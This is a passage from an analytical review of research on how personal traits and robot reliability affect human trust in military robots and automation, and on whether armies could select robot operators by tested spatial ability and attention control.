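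In interviews mentioned in the 2001 ARL report, Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The report suggests that people put more effort into doing a task themselves when failure would have very serious consequences. If so, soldiers in combat might neglect good automation for this reason too, even if they had never believed it to be perfect.

### Two more tests with security robots

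Later studies of robots have had inconsistent results on which part of the belief affects trust. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust in Autonomous Security Robots* (Lyons, Nam and colleagues, 2020), 316 online participants watched a two-minute video in which a security robot met three people working for the researchers and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. Participants then rated how much they trusted the robot and how much they wanted such robots in public and military settings.

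Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, placed 118 psychology students (62 men and 56 women) in the role of a soldier travelling ahead of a convoy with a robot. At each of 24 stops in a simulated town, the students looked around for about 20 seconds before the robot reported that the area was safe or threatening and gave its reasons. Half of the students received physical reasons, such as traces of chemicals, and the rest received psychological ones, such as signs of stress in people's faces. After each report, students rated their confidence in the robot and how likely they were to act on its recommendation, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one trust score.

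| Who rated their trust | High expectations | All-or-none thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator participants (two studies) and F-16 pilots | More trust | No relation |
| Online viewers in the study by Lyons and colleagues | Related to trust | Related to trust |
| Students in the study by Lin and colleagues | No significant relation (r = −0.07) | Less trust (r = −0.27) |

The students' result is almost the opposite of the pilots'. All-or-none thinking still predicted lower trust after Lin and colleagues accounted for other attitudes to robots (a standardised coefficient of −0.22). The link was strongest among students who read physical reasons (−0.41), but the difference from those who read psychological ones (−0.14) was not significant. The paper's text mistakenly reports the −0.41 as the figure for high expectations, which is −0.20 in the table of correlations.

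The students got no feedback on whether the robot was right. They could only compare its report with what they saw, and they trusted it much less when the two disagreed, for example when it called a street safe despite broken windows, smoke and angry people. Two of the 24 reports disagreed this plainly with the scene. An all-or-none thinker might take one of them as proof that the robot was broken and rate it low from then on. That would fit the theory well, but we can't tell from an average over 24 scenes whether ratings dropped after a suspicious report or were low from the beginning.

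The relation was also small, since a correlation of −0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between students, and it depended on the trust questionnaire used. On a second questionnaire, which students completed after the last scene, neither part of the belief had a significant relation to trust. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier study with written scenarios, in which people with higher scores on the same scale trusted robots more, not less.

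### When a partner lets people down

The Air Force Research Laboratory came closer to testing the prediction by measuring trust repeatedly as a partner's behaviour got worse. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a series of experiments with an investment game. The participant plays a banker who lends a runner between $1 and $7 in each of five rounds. The runner earns money by collecting boxes in a maze and sends some of it back. The participant believes that the runner is either a person or a humanlike robot, but in both cases watches a recording.

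The runner behaves well at first, returns only half of the loan in the third and fourth rounds, and behaves well again in the last round. In one version of the failure, it performs badly, bumping into buildings and searching where there are no boxes. In another, it performs well but breaks its promise and keeps the money. In a third, it collects boxes that benefit only itself. The participant loses the same proportion of the loan in every version, so the experimenters can compare a failure of ability with a failure of honesty or goodwill.

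One of these experiments, which the laboratory ran online, included the two-part scale. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking came to see the robot as significantly less benevolent after it let them down. This agrees with the 2015 result that all-or-none thinking is the part of the belief that matters, and it comes from measuring a change in how participants saw the robot.

This support is odd, however, because the theory is about competence. The clearest effect should have been on the robot's perceived ability after it navigated the maze badly, but Alarcon's results section reports an effect only on perceived benevolence. A later discussion in the same report adds an effect on perceived ability but gives no figures for it. If all-or-none thinkers judge a robot's intentions more harshly as well as its skill, they may be quick to condemn anyone, and the trait may have little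 to do with automation. Researchers would need to test whether the same people also judge a human partner more harshly after a mistake.

### A revised scale

In 2023, Gibson, Capiola, Alarcon and colleagues published an updated scale. They considered the original inadequate because its internal consistency had been poor. However, Lin and colleagues cite a study in which both parts of the original had good internal consistency (0.82). A scale that is consistent in one sample but not in another is a poor basis for comparing studies, and this may be one reason why the results above conflict.

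Gibson and colleagues also described the second part of the belief differently, defining the schema as high initial expectations together with low forgiveness after a system fails. Low forgiveness is closer to the behaviour the theory is meant to explain than is a belief that machines either work or are broken. This makes the scale more direct but a positive result less informative. If people who say they do not forgive machines then fail to forgive one, their answers have predicted their reaction without explaining it.

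The researchers wrote new statements and tested them in two studies, finding acceptable internal consistency in both. In the second study, the new and old scales were about equally good at predicting how trustworthy people found an automated system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

Better consistency should improve prediction slightly, because random noise in a questionnaire weakens its correlations with other measures. If consistency rose from 0.6 to 0.8, a correlation of 0.30 would rise by a factor of √(0.8 ÷ 0.6), to about 0.35. The similar performance of the two scales is therefore no reason to go back to the old one, but it does suggest that poor measurement was not hiding a strong effect of the schema on trust.

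### Do people judge machines more harshly than humans?

Another part of the theory is that people in general hold machines to a higher standard than humans. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of this idea. Online participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with support from what they believed was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. The researchers measured trust and use of the advice throughout, as well as how reliable participants thought the adviser was.

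Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the human novice least, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order. Trust fell when errors occurred and recovered when they stopped. People forgave the AI as readily as the humans. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people have an *imperfect* automation schema, meaning they expect a machine to perform worse than a skilled human.

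Their results conflict less with the early experiments than that conclusion suggests. The human aid in Dzindolet's prediction task was a previous participant, probably another student with no special skill at finding soldiers. Students expected the detector to do better than this person, just as Rieger's participants trusted the AI more than the novice. People may seem biased towards or against machines depending on which human the machine is compared with. A soldier's alternative to a scouting robot may be an experienced scout, in which case the expert is the relevant comparison.

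The finding on forgiveness is stronger evidence against the theory. If people saw machines as nearly infallible, they should have lost more trust in the AI than in the humans after the same error. Other evidence is mixed. Alarcon cites an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people at first trusted a computer's advice on number patterns more than a human's, but lost trust in the computer faster as the advice got worse.

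Alarcon's experiments gave conflicting results. A poor performance in the maze harmed the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than the human's when participants played the investment game in person, but harmed the human's more when they played online. In the first experiment, where the partner returned less than it had promised, whether the partner was a robot or a human made no significant difference. In the in-person experiment on ability, goodwill and honesty, participants said they trusted the robot less, but after a betrayal they reduced the money they put at risk by about as much with either partner.

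Even if Rieger and colleagues are right about the average person, some individuals may still hold the schema. Forgiveness could be equal on average because a minority of all-or-none thinkers react sharply to a machine's errors while other people are more lenient towards machines than towards humans. To test this, researchers would need to give participants the questionnaire before they work with an AI or a human, then relate their scores to how they react to each. Most experiments so far have either used the questionnaire or compared reactions to an AI and a human, but not both.

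### Errors that nobody notices

Recent writers on AI still use the schema as an explanation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, and suggests that this may be because they expect flawless performance and overreact to errors. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) uses the schema to explain nearly the opposite behaviour. Many ChatGPT users trusted its output even though it sometimes invented sources, and the paper suggests that they began by assuming the machine was perfect.

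Expecting automation to be perfect is used to explain both too little trust and too much, which can make the theory seem able to explain any result. The two explanations are compatible only if the people who trusted too little noticed errors and those who trusted too much did not. For example, a reference invented by an AI looks like a real one, so a user who never looks it up has no reason to lose trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) cites experimental evidence that people frequently follow AI advice even when it contradicts other information or their own judgement, which suggests that overtrust also often persists when people have reason to doubt the advice.

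An operator can discover a robot's false alarm by checking the alert, but a miss gives her nothing to check, so she may learn of it late or not at all. An all-or-none thinker might therefore quickly stop trusting a robot prone to false alarms but keep trusting an equally unreliable one prone to misses. Researchers could test this with RoboLeader by giving operators the questionnaire beforehand and recording whether they accept RoboLeader's next recommendation after each mistake they detect.

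## How large are these effects, and do they hold for serving soldiers?

A trait can affect how people use a robot and still matter far less than how well the robot works. One US bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts. A combat robot called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, but US soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. These soldiers may have differed in their propensity to trust, but differences between the robots could also explain why they treated them so differently.

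Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, recount both cases and then compare how strongly trust depends on the person, the robot and the environment, meaning the team and the task. They worked under a contract with the U.S. Army Research Laboratory (ARL), and Chen, who led the RoboLeader experiments, was one of the six authors. The article also appears in ARL's 2013 collection of its research, *Autonomous Systems*.

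### The person compared with the robot

Hancock and colleagues found 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten had usable correlations with trust, and eleven had usable comparisons between groups. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) later extended the work from robots to all kinds of automation, using 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 comparisons from 30.

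| Influence on trust | Correlation with trust | Difference between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Person (robots, 2011) | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Robot (2011) | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance only (2011) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Environment (2011) | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Person (all automation, 2016) | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Automation (2016) | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Squaring the correlation between a factor and trust gives the share of the variation in trust that the factor accounts for. In the 2011 analysis, the robot's performance accounts for about 12% and the person's characteristics for less than 1%. In the 2016 analysis, the automation's characteristics account for about 17% and the person's for about 3%.

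The evidence behind the 2011 figures for person-related factors is weak. The difference of −0.02 comes from only two studies, which found 0.01 and −0.88. Those results average −0.02 only if the second study gets about 3% of the weight, equivalent to seven of the 202 participants, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The correlation of 0.09 is better supported. It comes from seven studies with 727 people and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.19.

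Some personal characteristics may still have larger effects than the average of 0.09. Hancock and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for chance, the correlations varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.36 (a variance of 0.13). One standard deviation either side of the average covers correlations from −0.27 to 0.45. If one characteristic raises trust and another lowers it, their correlations can average close to zero even though both matter.

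The "person" category also includes much besides lasting traits, such as training, workload and situation awareness. Hancock and colleagues list attention and propensity to trust among the subjects researchers had hardly studied. They cite the gunner experiment but did not include it in their analysis, and their rule against studies of decision aids would have excluded its target-recognition aid. The studies they included cover subjects such as robot assistants for older people, humanlike robots and cultural differences in following a robot's advice. They warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant.

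In the 2016 analysis, the person and the automation have almost equal effects in comparisons between groups (0.49 and 0.53) but very different correlations. This may be because experimenters can create differences between groups of people, for instance by training only one group. They can't assign people a lasting trait, so the correlation of 0.16 is probably a better guide to the effect of traits.

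How the person's effect on trust compares with the robot's also depends on how much the robots in the experiment differ. Experimenters will usually find a larger robot effect if they compare a robot that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time than if they compare 85% with 90%. They can choose that difference, but the range of people in the experiment depends on who volunteers.

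The difference between the robots may account for most of the difference in trust between Sgt. Talon's unit and the soldiers who rejected SWORD. Within each unit everyone had the same robot, so differences in trust come from the soldiers, their jobs and what they have seen the robot do.

In the security-robot experiment by Lin and colleagues, students' trust averaged about 4 on a five-point scale when the robot's report matched the visible danger, and about 2.5 when it did not. All-or-none thinking correlated with trust at −0.27, which would put the high and low halves of the sample about 0.43 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation on a five-point scale can't be much above 2, so that gap could be at most about 0.9 points. Whether the report matched the scene therefore made at least half a point more difference to trust than this trait did.

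### What later reviews changed

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 successor to the first meta-analysis, kept the three categories and found specific factors in each that significantly influenced trust. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), the personal factors included personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots, along with two new ones, satisfaction with the interaction and expectations of the robot's performance. The robot's characteristics still affected trust more than the person's, as *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* also reports.

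There is now evidence that several personal factors influence trust, whereas in 2011 there was little evidence for any. But this is only modest support for the five traits. Satisfaction with an interaction depends partly on how well the robot performed, so it is not a lasting difference between people. Expected performance is closer to the high-expectations part of the perfect automation schema, though an expectation about one robot may come from that robot's reputation.

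*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research from January 2011 to mid-2020. It sorted experiments by what made the participant vulnerable: depending on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, risking money, or being close to a large, heavy machine. Experiments on the robot's competence were the most likely to show gains in trust.

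However, the four kinds of experiment did not differ significantly when compared with one another. The result was significant only when each kind was analysed separately, so it shows that trust rose in experiments on competence but not that it rose more than in the others. McKenna and colleagues classified situations rather than people, so their work supports the importance of reliability but does not test any of the five traits.

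### What thirty people can show

Suppose a trait and a trust score have a true correlation of 0.3, larger than the average for personal factors in either meta-analysis. If both follow a bell curve, people in the high half of the trait average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and those in the low half average 0.8 below it. The halves are therefore 1.6 standard deviations apart on the trait and about half a standard deviation apart in trust (1.6 × 0.3). A randomly chosen person from the high half would report more trust than one from the low half about 64% of the time.

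With 15 people in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size. The observed gap must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant at the usual .05 threshold, and a study of 30 people would find one that large only about one time in four. The table shows the approximate chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with a median split and with exact scores.

| Number of people | Median split | Exact scores |
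|---|---|---|
| 24 (as in the gunner experiment) | 20% | 30% |
| 30 (as in the 2010 and 2013 RoboLeader experiments) | 25% | 35% |
| 40 (as in the 2011 RoboLeader experiment) | 35% | 45% |
| 85 | 60% | 80% |
| 130 | 80% | 95% |

A median split therefore wastes about as much information as discarding a third of the participants.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations but only gaps above 0.75 are significant, every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect by at least half. Researchers who use the published figure to choose a sample size will recruit too few people.

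Testing whether a trait matters with one kind of robot and not another requires a much larger sample. Suppose that attentional control makes a difference of half a standard deviation when a robot is prone to misses and none when it is prone to false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting this contrast with a median split, an experimenter would need about 520 people, half with each robot. Chen and Terrence had 24 participants. Their result could still be correct if the true contrast is much larger than half a standard deviation, but their experiment was too small to estimate its size with any precision.

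Researchers usually deal with small samples by pooling them. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) does this for personality and people's acceptance of robots.

### Many traits and many outcomes

Testing several traits against several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. An experimenter who tests five traits against four outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If no trait has any effect and the comparisons are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. The chance is somewhat lower in practice because outcomes overlap, as when someone who finds more targets also answers more questions about the map.

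Low power makes the problem worse. In a study of 30 people that uses a median split, 100 comparisons might include 20 with a real correlation of 0.3 and 80 with no real correlation. About five of the 20 would be significant, and so would about four of the 80. Nearly half of the significant results would be false, even if the experimenter had followed the usual rules.

One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, p would have to be below .0025. The main links that ARL found between traits and performance with the gunnery aid and RoboLeader have p values between about .006 and .045, so none would pass. The clearest result that would pass is that people with high attentional control responded faster to the gauges, a task that did not involve RoboLeader.

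But a strict threshold would also miss real effects. With that threshold, a study of 30 people that used a median split would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in 25, so failing the test is not evidence that a trait has no effect.

### When experiments agree

A better defence of the ARL findings is that some recurred. If a trait has no effect, an experiment has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction. Two independent experiments would both do so about once in 1,600 tries. This figure assumes that researchers chose the comparison in advance. Choosing it afterwards from several traits and outcomes makes a coincidence much more likely.

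Spatial ability has predicted performance most consistently. People with higher scores found significantly more targets in the gunner experiment and in the RoboLeader experiments of 2010 and 2011. If the true correlation were only 0.3, three experiments this small would rarely all find a significant effect. Either the true effect is larger, or the researchers' choice of measures helped produce these results. A larger effect is plausible, because Schuster and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between spatial ability and route planning among 60 students. But the results are less consistent for any one spatial test, as the 2013 convoy experiment showed.

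Misses did more harm to people with low attentional control in two experiments, which used different tasks and different people. Gamers scored higher on situation awareness in three RoboLeader experiments, but if gaming made no difference, all three results would still favour gamers one time in eight. The same laboratory ran all these experiments with similar tests, so any flaw in its methods could have affected them all. Both findings also concern performance rather than trust.

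People with high and low attentional control gave similar trust ratings in the gunner experiment and in the 2011 and 2013 RoboLeader experiments. Given the sample sizes, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three experiments would miss a true correlation of 0.3. Their agreement is therefore good evidence against a strong link between attentional control and trust, but not against a modest one.

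### Who took part

A reliable finding about students may not apply to soldiers. The next table adds two studies of people in military service or training. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with students and older adults. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) studied soldiers during live-fire exercises.

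| Study | Who took part | Which of the five traits | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner experiment, 2008 | 24 students | Attentional control, spatial ability | Targets found, trust ratings |
| RoboLeader, 2010 | 30 people from the Orlando area | Attentional control, spatial ability, gaming | Targets found, situation awareness |
| RoboLeader with errors, 2011 | 40 people from the Orlando area | Attentional control, spatial ability, gaming | Routes changed, targets found, trust ratings |
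| RoboLeader in a convoy, 2013 | 30 adults with an average age of about 25 | Attentional control, spatial ability, gaming | Targets found, situation awareness, trust ratings |
| Schuster and colleagues | 120 students | Spatial ability, gaming | Route planning |
| Clare | 48 students and researchers, five with military service | Gaming | Trust ratings, interventions, area searched |
| Merritt and Ilgen | 255 students | Propensity to trust | Trust ratings |
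| Pearson and colleagues | 126 students | Propensity to trust | Trust ratings |
| Lyons and colleagues | 316 online participants | Perfect automation schema | Trust ratings |
| Lin and colleagues | 118 students | Perfect automation schema | Trust ratings |
| Study of the ground-collision system | F-16 pilots | Perfect automation schema | Trust ratings |
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 Army aviators | Propensity to trust | Trust ratings, logged use |
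| Pak and colleagues | 53 cadets, 59 students, 36 older adults | None | Trust ratings of written scenarios |
| Brewer and colleagues | 12 soldiers | None | Trust ratings, gunnery scores |

In these studies, researchers measured propensity to trust and the perfect automation schema in service members, but not attentional control, spatial ability or gaming. All the service members in the trait studies were aviators. A pilot may relate to a system that takes over the controls differently from how an infantry soldier relates to a scouting robot.

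The results are most consistent for propensity to trust. In both students and Army aviators, it was linked to stated trust but only weakly, if at all, to use of the automation. The F-16 pilots' results on the perfect automation schema match those of some civilian groups but not others.

The link between spatial ability and finding targets probably holds for serving soldiers too, since a soldier with the same display has to do the same searching. The size of the effect is harder to predict. If robot operators in an army varied only half as much in spatial ability as the people in the experiments, a correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.16, because everything else that affects performance would vary as much as before.

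Military samples can also be more varied than student samples, however. In the study by Pak and colleagues, scores for complacency potential had a standard deviation of 5.2 among cadets and 3.6 among students. The wider spread would have made any effect of this characteristic easier to see among the cadets.

### West Point cadets

In an online survey, Pak and colleagues gave participants 16 short stories about consumer technology, in random order. The stories covered consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The device worked properly in half of the stories and failed in the other half. In one of the failures, a rancher's weather radio sounded an alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away. Some devices only gave information, while others made a decision or acted, such as a pacemaker that adjusted someone's heart rate. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the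 character should trust the technology.

The researchers expected cadets to trust the technology more than students did, and to lose less trust when it failed. They reasoned that military training encourages discipline and adherence to rules. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the groups responded to the stories very differently.

| Average trust rating | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
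|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable device | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Unreliable device | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Device that gives information | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Device that decides or acts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Students trusted reliable devices about two points more than unreliable ones, but cadets' trust did not differ significantly between the two. Cadets did, however, trust devices that gave information over two points more than devices that decided or acted. They gave their lowest trust rating, 2.7, to health devices that acted without the user.

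If cadets respond to military robots in the same way, experiments on students would overstate how readily soldiers adjust their trust to a robot's reliability. They might also overstate how much soldiers initially trust an agent such as RoboLeader, which proposes decisions. Pak and colleagues conclude that their result limits how far findings from college samples generalize to soldiers.

The evidence for this is indirect. The cadets judged what a fictional character should do with a household or medical device, but never used one themselves. Each story featured a different device, so the study didn't compare a reliable pacemaker with an unreliable one. The students read the same stories, so the choice of devices alone can't explain why the groups differed. But the cadets may have known more about some devices or judged them by something other than the failure in the story. A person can also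 reasonably keep their opinion of a technology after reading one anecdote.

Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets see automation as a teammate and that their culture requires them to trust authority and teammates, but they did not measure these beliefs. They also cite an earlier experiment in which civilian students doing a military task were similarly insensitive to reliability, so military culture is not the only possible cause.

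Complacency potential, the one relevant personal characteristic the study measured, does not explain why cadets and students judged particular devices very differently. The average score was 51.6 for cadets and 51.5 for students, on a scale from 16 to 80, so the two groups had almost the same stated attitude to automation in general. The study does not show whether cadets with high scores judged the devices differently from cadets with low scores. That comparison is needed to see whether the trait works the same way in both groups.

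Cadets are also an imperfect stand-in for serving soldiers. They were 19.5 years old on average, less than a year older than the students, and were still training to become officers.

### Crews at Fort Carson

Brewer and colleagues studied soldiers who were much more like the people who would use armed robots. In 2020, ARL researchers joined an Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which a platoon tested weaponised robotic combat vehicles. Eight soldiers worked as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles, controlling them from inside modified armoured vehicles crewed by four others. The soldiers trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the live-fire exercise.

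Three of the four robotic-vehicle crews scored at least 600 out of 700. The fourth, which had the least experience, scored 299 after failing to identify and hit targets quickly enough. Despite these generally good scores, the soldiers did not trust the robotic vehicles much. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 and gunners rated it at 3.5. The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, so the crews' scores measure how well they could shoot with the equipment, not how much they relied on its autonomy.

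This low trust may have been an accurate judgment of the vehicles rather than undertrust. They were at an early stage of development, had technical faults and could drive themselves only at limited speeds. In reviews after the exercises, soldiers mentioned concerns about safety and reliability, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the systems may not have made it clear what had gone wrong when they failed.

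The soldiers also differed in how much they trusted the systems that gave them a view around the vehicle, such as 360-degree cameras. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robotic-vehicle gunners' trust ratings averaged 51 with a standard deviation of 37, so some trusted the systems a great deal and others hardly at all. Brewer and colleagues attribute some of the variation to faults in the displays. They reported no measures of attentional control, spatial ability, gaming, propensity to trust or the perfect automation schema, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from lasting differences between the soldiers.

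The soldier's job may have mattered too. Operators rated the robotic vehicles lower than gunners did, and the gap in trustworthiness was about 1.5 standard deviations, three times what a trait correlation of 0.3 would produce. But these ratings came from only eight soldiers. The operators' averages are all multiples of one-seventh and the gunners' are all multiples of one-sixth, which implies 13 sets of ratings, so some soldiers must have answered more than once, perhaps in both jobs.

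Soldiers in a crew may also adopt one another's opinions. The gunners considered the vehicles' self-driving a problem even though they did not use it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators had influenced them. Most of the trait experiments tested people one at a time, so participants could not learn distrust from a colleague. In a crew, a gunner with a high propensity to trust might still distrust a robot because the operator does.

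## Could an army select operators by these traits?

An army could give its robots to the people most likely to use them well. In *The Effects of Operator Spatial Perception and Sensory Feedback* (Lathan and Tracey, 2002), participants took four tests of spatial ability, then steered a robot through a maze by remote control. Those with higher scores finished faster and made fewer errors. Chen and colleagues report that Lathan and Tracey suggested military missions would benefit from operators chosen for high spatial ability.

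ARL's experiments give the proposal some support, since people with higher spatial ability usually found more targets. But people steering a robot by hand receive no advice to accept or reject, so the maze experiment's findings about driving skill don't show who would notice a bad recommendation.

### What drone crews think the job needs

The US Air Force has studied what similar work requires. In *Important and Critical Psychological Attributes of USAF MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper*, Chappelle, McDonald and McMillan (2011) asked 82 people from units that flew these two armed drones what it takes to pilot them. The group included commanders, pilots, instructors, flight surgeons and the sensor operators who run the cameras and mark targets.

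The researchers listed 130 attributes, merged duplicates and dropped any that seemed to come from training. A separate group of experts then rated the rest, and only attributes on which at least 90% agreed stayed on the list. These included spatial processing, memory, sustained and divided attention, and how quickly and accurately a person takes in information. The personality traits included composure, decisiveness and humility, none of which concerns trust in machines.

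An earlier study of the sensor operator's job, *Psychological Attributes Critical to the Performance of MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper* (Chappelle, McDonald and King, 2010), used similar methods with 69 experienced crew members and identified 21 attributes. Thirteen pilots made the final check, although they were not sensor operators themselves.

These experts named what they believed mattered, but the researchers did not test whether crew members with more spatial ability did the job better. Expert opinion is still a sensible starting point for choosing tests.

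The 2010 study also gives a practical reason for selection. Many sensor operators were image analysts in their first year of service who often knew little about drone work and whom the Air Force had assigned to it involuntarily. If a service assigns people to a job anyway, it might as well choose those with an aptitude for it.

### What the services already test

The US Air Force first drew its drone pilots from people trained on manned aircraft. In 2009 it created a separate career and a course for officers who had never flown, and it selects them much as it selects other pilots, according to Carretta (2013), in *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*. In a study of drone crews, *Identifying Best Bet Entry-Level Selection Measures for US Air Force*, Paullin, Ingerick and colleagues (2011) concluded that the Air Force already had,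 or could obtain, adequate tests for most of the 21 characteristics they judged critical. They found no suitable test that measured multitasking without also measuring hand control, so they wrote one.

The Navy moved more slowly and had no standard method for selecting drone operators when Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014) wrote *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*. In a report for the Office of Naval Research, experts from the Navy, Air Force and Army rated the importance of 115 attributes. The report recommended that the services develop a battery of tests. By 2022, the services had spent more than a decade working on a shared way to select drone operators, according to *Call Signs*, a newsletter for the Navy's aerospace psychologists.

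Lathan and Tracey's proposal is already partly policy for drones. The Air Force and Navy use spatial tests to select operators of both manned and unmanned aircraft, and the Army uses one for aviation applicants. Testing ordinary recruits is also practical. According to a book from the National Academies Press, the enlistment test has measured spatial ability in large groups. But few studies have checked whether selection methods for drone operators predict later results, and their samples were small. A test that suits drone pilots may also be poor at predicting who can supervise a ground robot from a moving vehicle.

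### New tests for Navy flight students

Some of the best recent evidence on spatial and attention tests comes from naval aviation. In *Evaluation of New Measures of Spatial Ability and Attention Control*, Coyne, Draheim and colleagues (2024) tested 114 Navy flight students before their training began, then compared the scores with the students' results in an introductory course of about eight weeks.

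The new spatial test, the Terrain Orientation Task, shows a north-up map beside a drone's view of the same ground. Students match landmarks in the two pictures to work out which way the drone is heading. One measure of performance is the number of correct answers divided by the time taken.

The three attention tests took less than nine minutes altogether. In one, the word "red" might appear in blue letters, and the student had to pick the answer that named the letters' colour. The answers could also appear in misleading colours.

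| Measure | Correlation with grades | Correlation with setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score from the existing battery | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| Existing spatial test | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| New terrain test | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| New attention tests, combined | 0.39 | −0.20 |

A setback is a part of the academic work that a student had to repeat. All the students had taken the existing spatial test to get into flight training, but their scores predicted neither outcome.

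The Navy already has the composite score, so the new tests are useful only if they improve on its predictions. The composite alone accounted for 24% of the variation in grades, and adding the new tests raised this to 28%. The attention tests contributed significantly to that increase, but the terrain test did not. Neither improved the prediction of setbacks. No test predicted which students would leave the course, but only 12 of 109 left because of poor performance, so any link would have been hard to detect.

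These grades come from classroom work on the basics of aviation. The students did not have to decide whether to believe a robot, and someone could do well on every test and still overtrust one. ARL's work was open to doubt because it relied on people's descriptions of their own attention, but these results show that three short tests can measure attention control well enough to predict grades that matter to a military service.

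A larger study of 307 flight students, *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing*, also found significant but weaker correlations with classroom grades, at 0.17 for the terrain test and 0.22 and 0.29 for two of the attention tests. The students' scores on the cube comparison test, which ARL had used, correlated with classroom grades at 0.25 but not significantly with either of two flying scores. Cube scores also did not predict how well people supervised robots in the 2013 convoy experiment, so an army would need to choose a spatial test that suits the particular job.

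### How much selection could gain

The expected gain from selection is the test's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the average test score of the people chosen, measured in standard deviations above the mean. If an army takes the top 30% on a test whose scores follow a bell curve, their average score is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.25, which is typical of the larger Navy study, their expected performance is about 0.29 standard deviations above that of an unselected group (0.25 × 1.16).

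The average person chosen this way would outperform about 61% of unselected people. If 20% of an unselected group would fail training, about 12% of the chosen group would. That is valuable when training is expensive. The Navy has spent about $250,000 on each student by the start of primary flight training, and according to a 2002 estimate, twice as many would drop out without its test battery. Training someone to operate a small ground robot presumably costs much less, so each failure avoided would save less.

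The next table shows how the gain depends on the share of people chosen. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.10, roughly the value expected between propensity to trust and use of a machine.

| Share chosen | Average score of those chosen | Gain if correlation is 0.25 | Gain if correlation is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Top 18% (about 1,100 Navy pilots from 6,000 applicants) | 1.45 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
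| Top 30% | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Top 90% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Selection works best when an army needs a few specialists and has many applicants. If 90% of soldiers must work with robots, the army can leave out only the lowest-scoring tenth, so it gains almost nothing.

An army that gave robots to every unit could still use the scores to assign jobs. If each crew of four gave its robot to the member with the highest score, the operators would average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain would be 0.26, nearly as much as from taking the top 30%, and the army would not have to turn anyone away. But the other three would average below the mean on the trait, which matters if driving and gunnery also depend on it.

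These figures overstate the benefit of a new test if a service already uses a good one. In the 2024 Navy study, the increase from 24% to 28% of variation explained corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.49 to 0.53. Choosing the top 30% with the improved formula instead of the old one would raise average grades by only about 0.05 standard deviations. However, the Navy could follow only students who had already passed selection, and the correlations would probably be higher among all applicants.

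### When a job depends on the score

A test may stop predicting performance once people have a reason to prepare for it. The spatial test in the Navy's battery, the Direction Orientation Task, shows a drone's heading on a map and asks applicants to pick out one of four car parks in the view from its camera. In an early Air Force study of almost 1,000 flight students, it predicted both grades and dropout. The Navy adopted it in 2013, and at first it predicted success there too. Applicants' scores then rose year by year, and the test stopped improving on the predictions made by the rest of the battery.

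*Process-based measures in high-stakes testing* compares students' official scores on this test with their scores when they retook it in a laboratory, usually more than a year later, with nothing depending on the result. The laboratory scores correlated with classroom grades at 0.26, and the official scores at −0.03. The two sets of scores barely correlated with each other (0.03).

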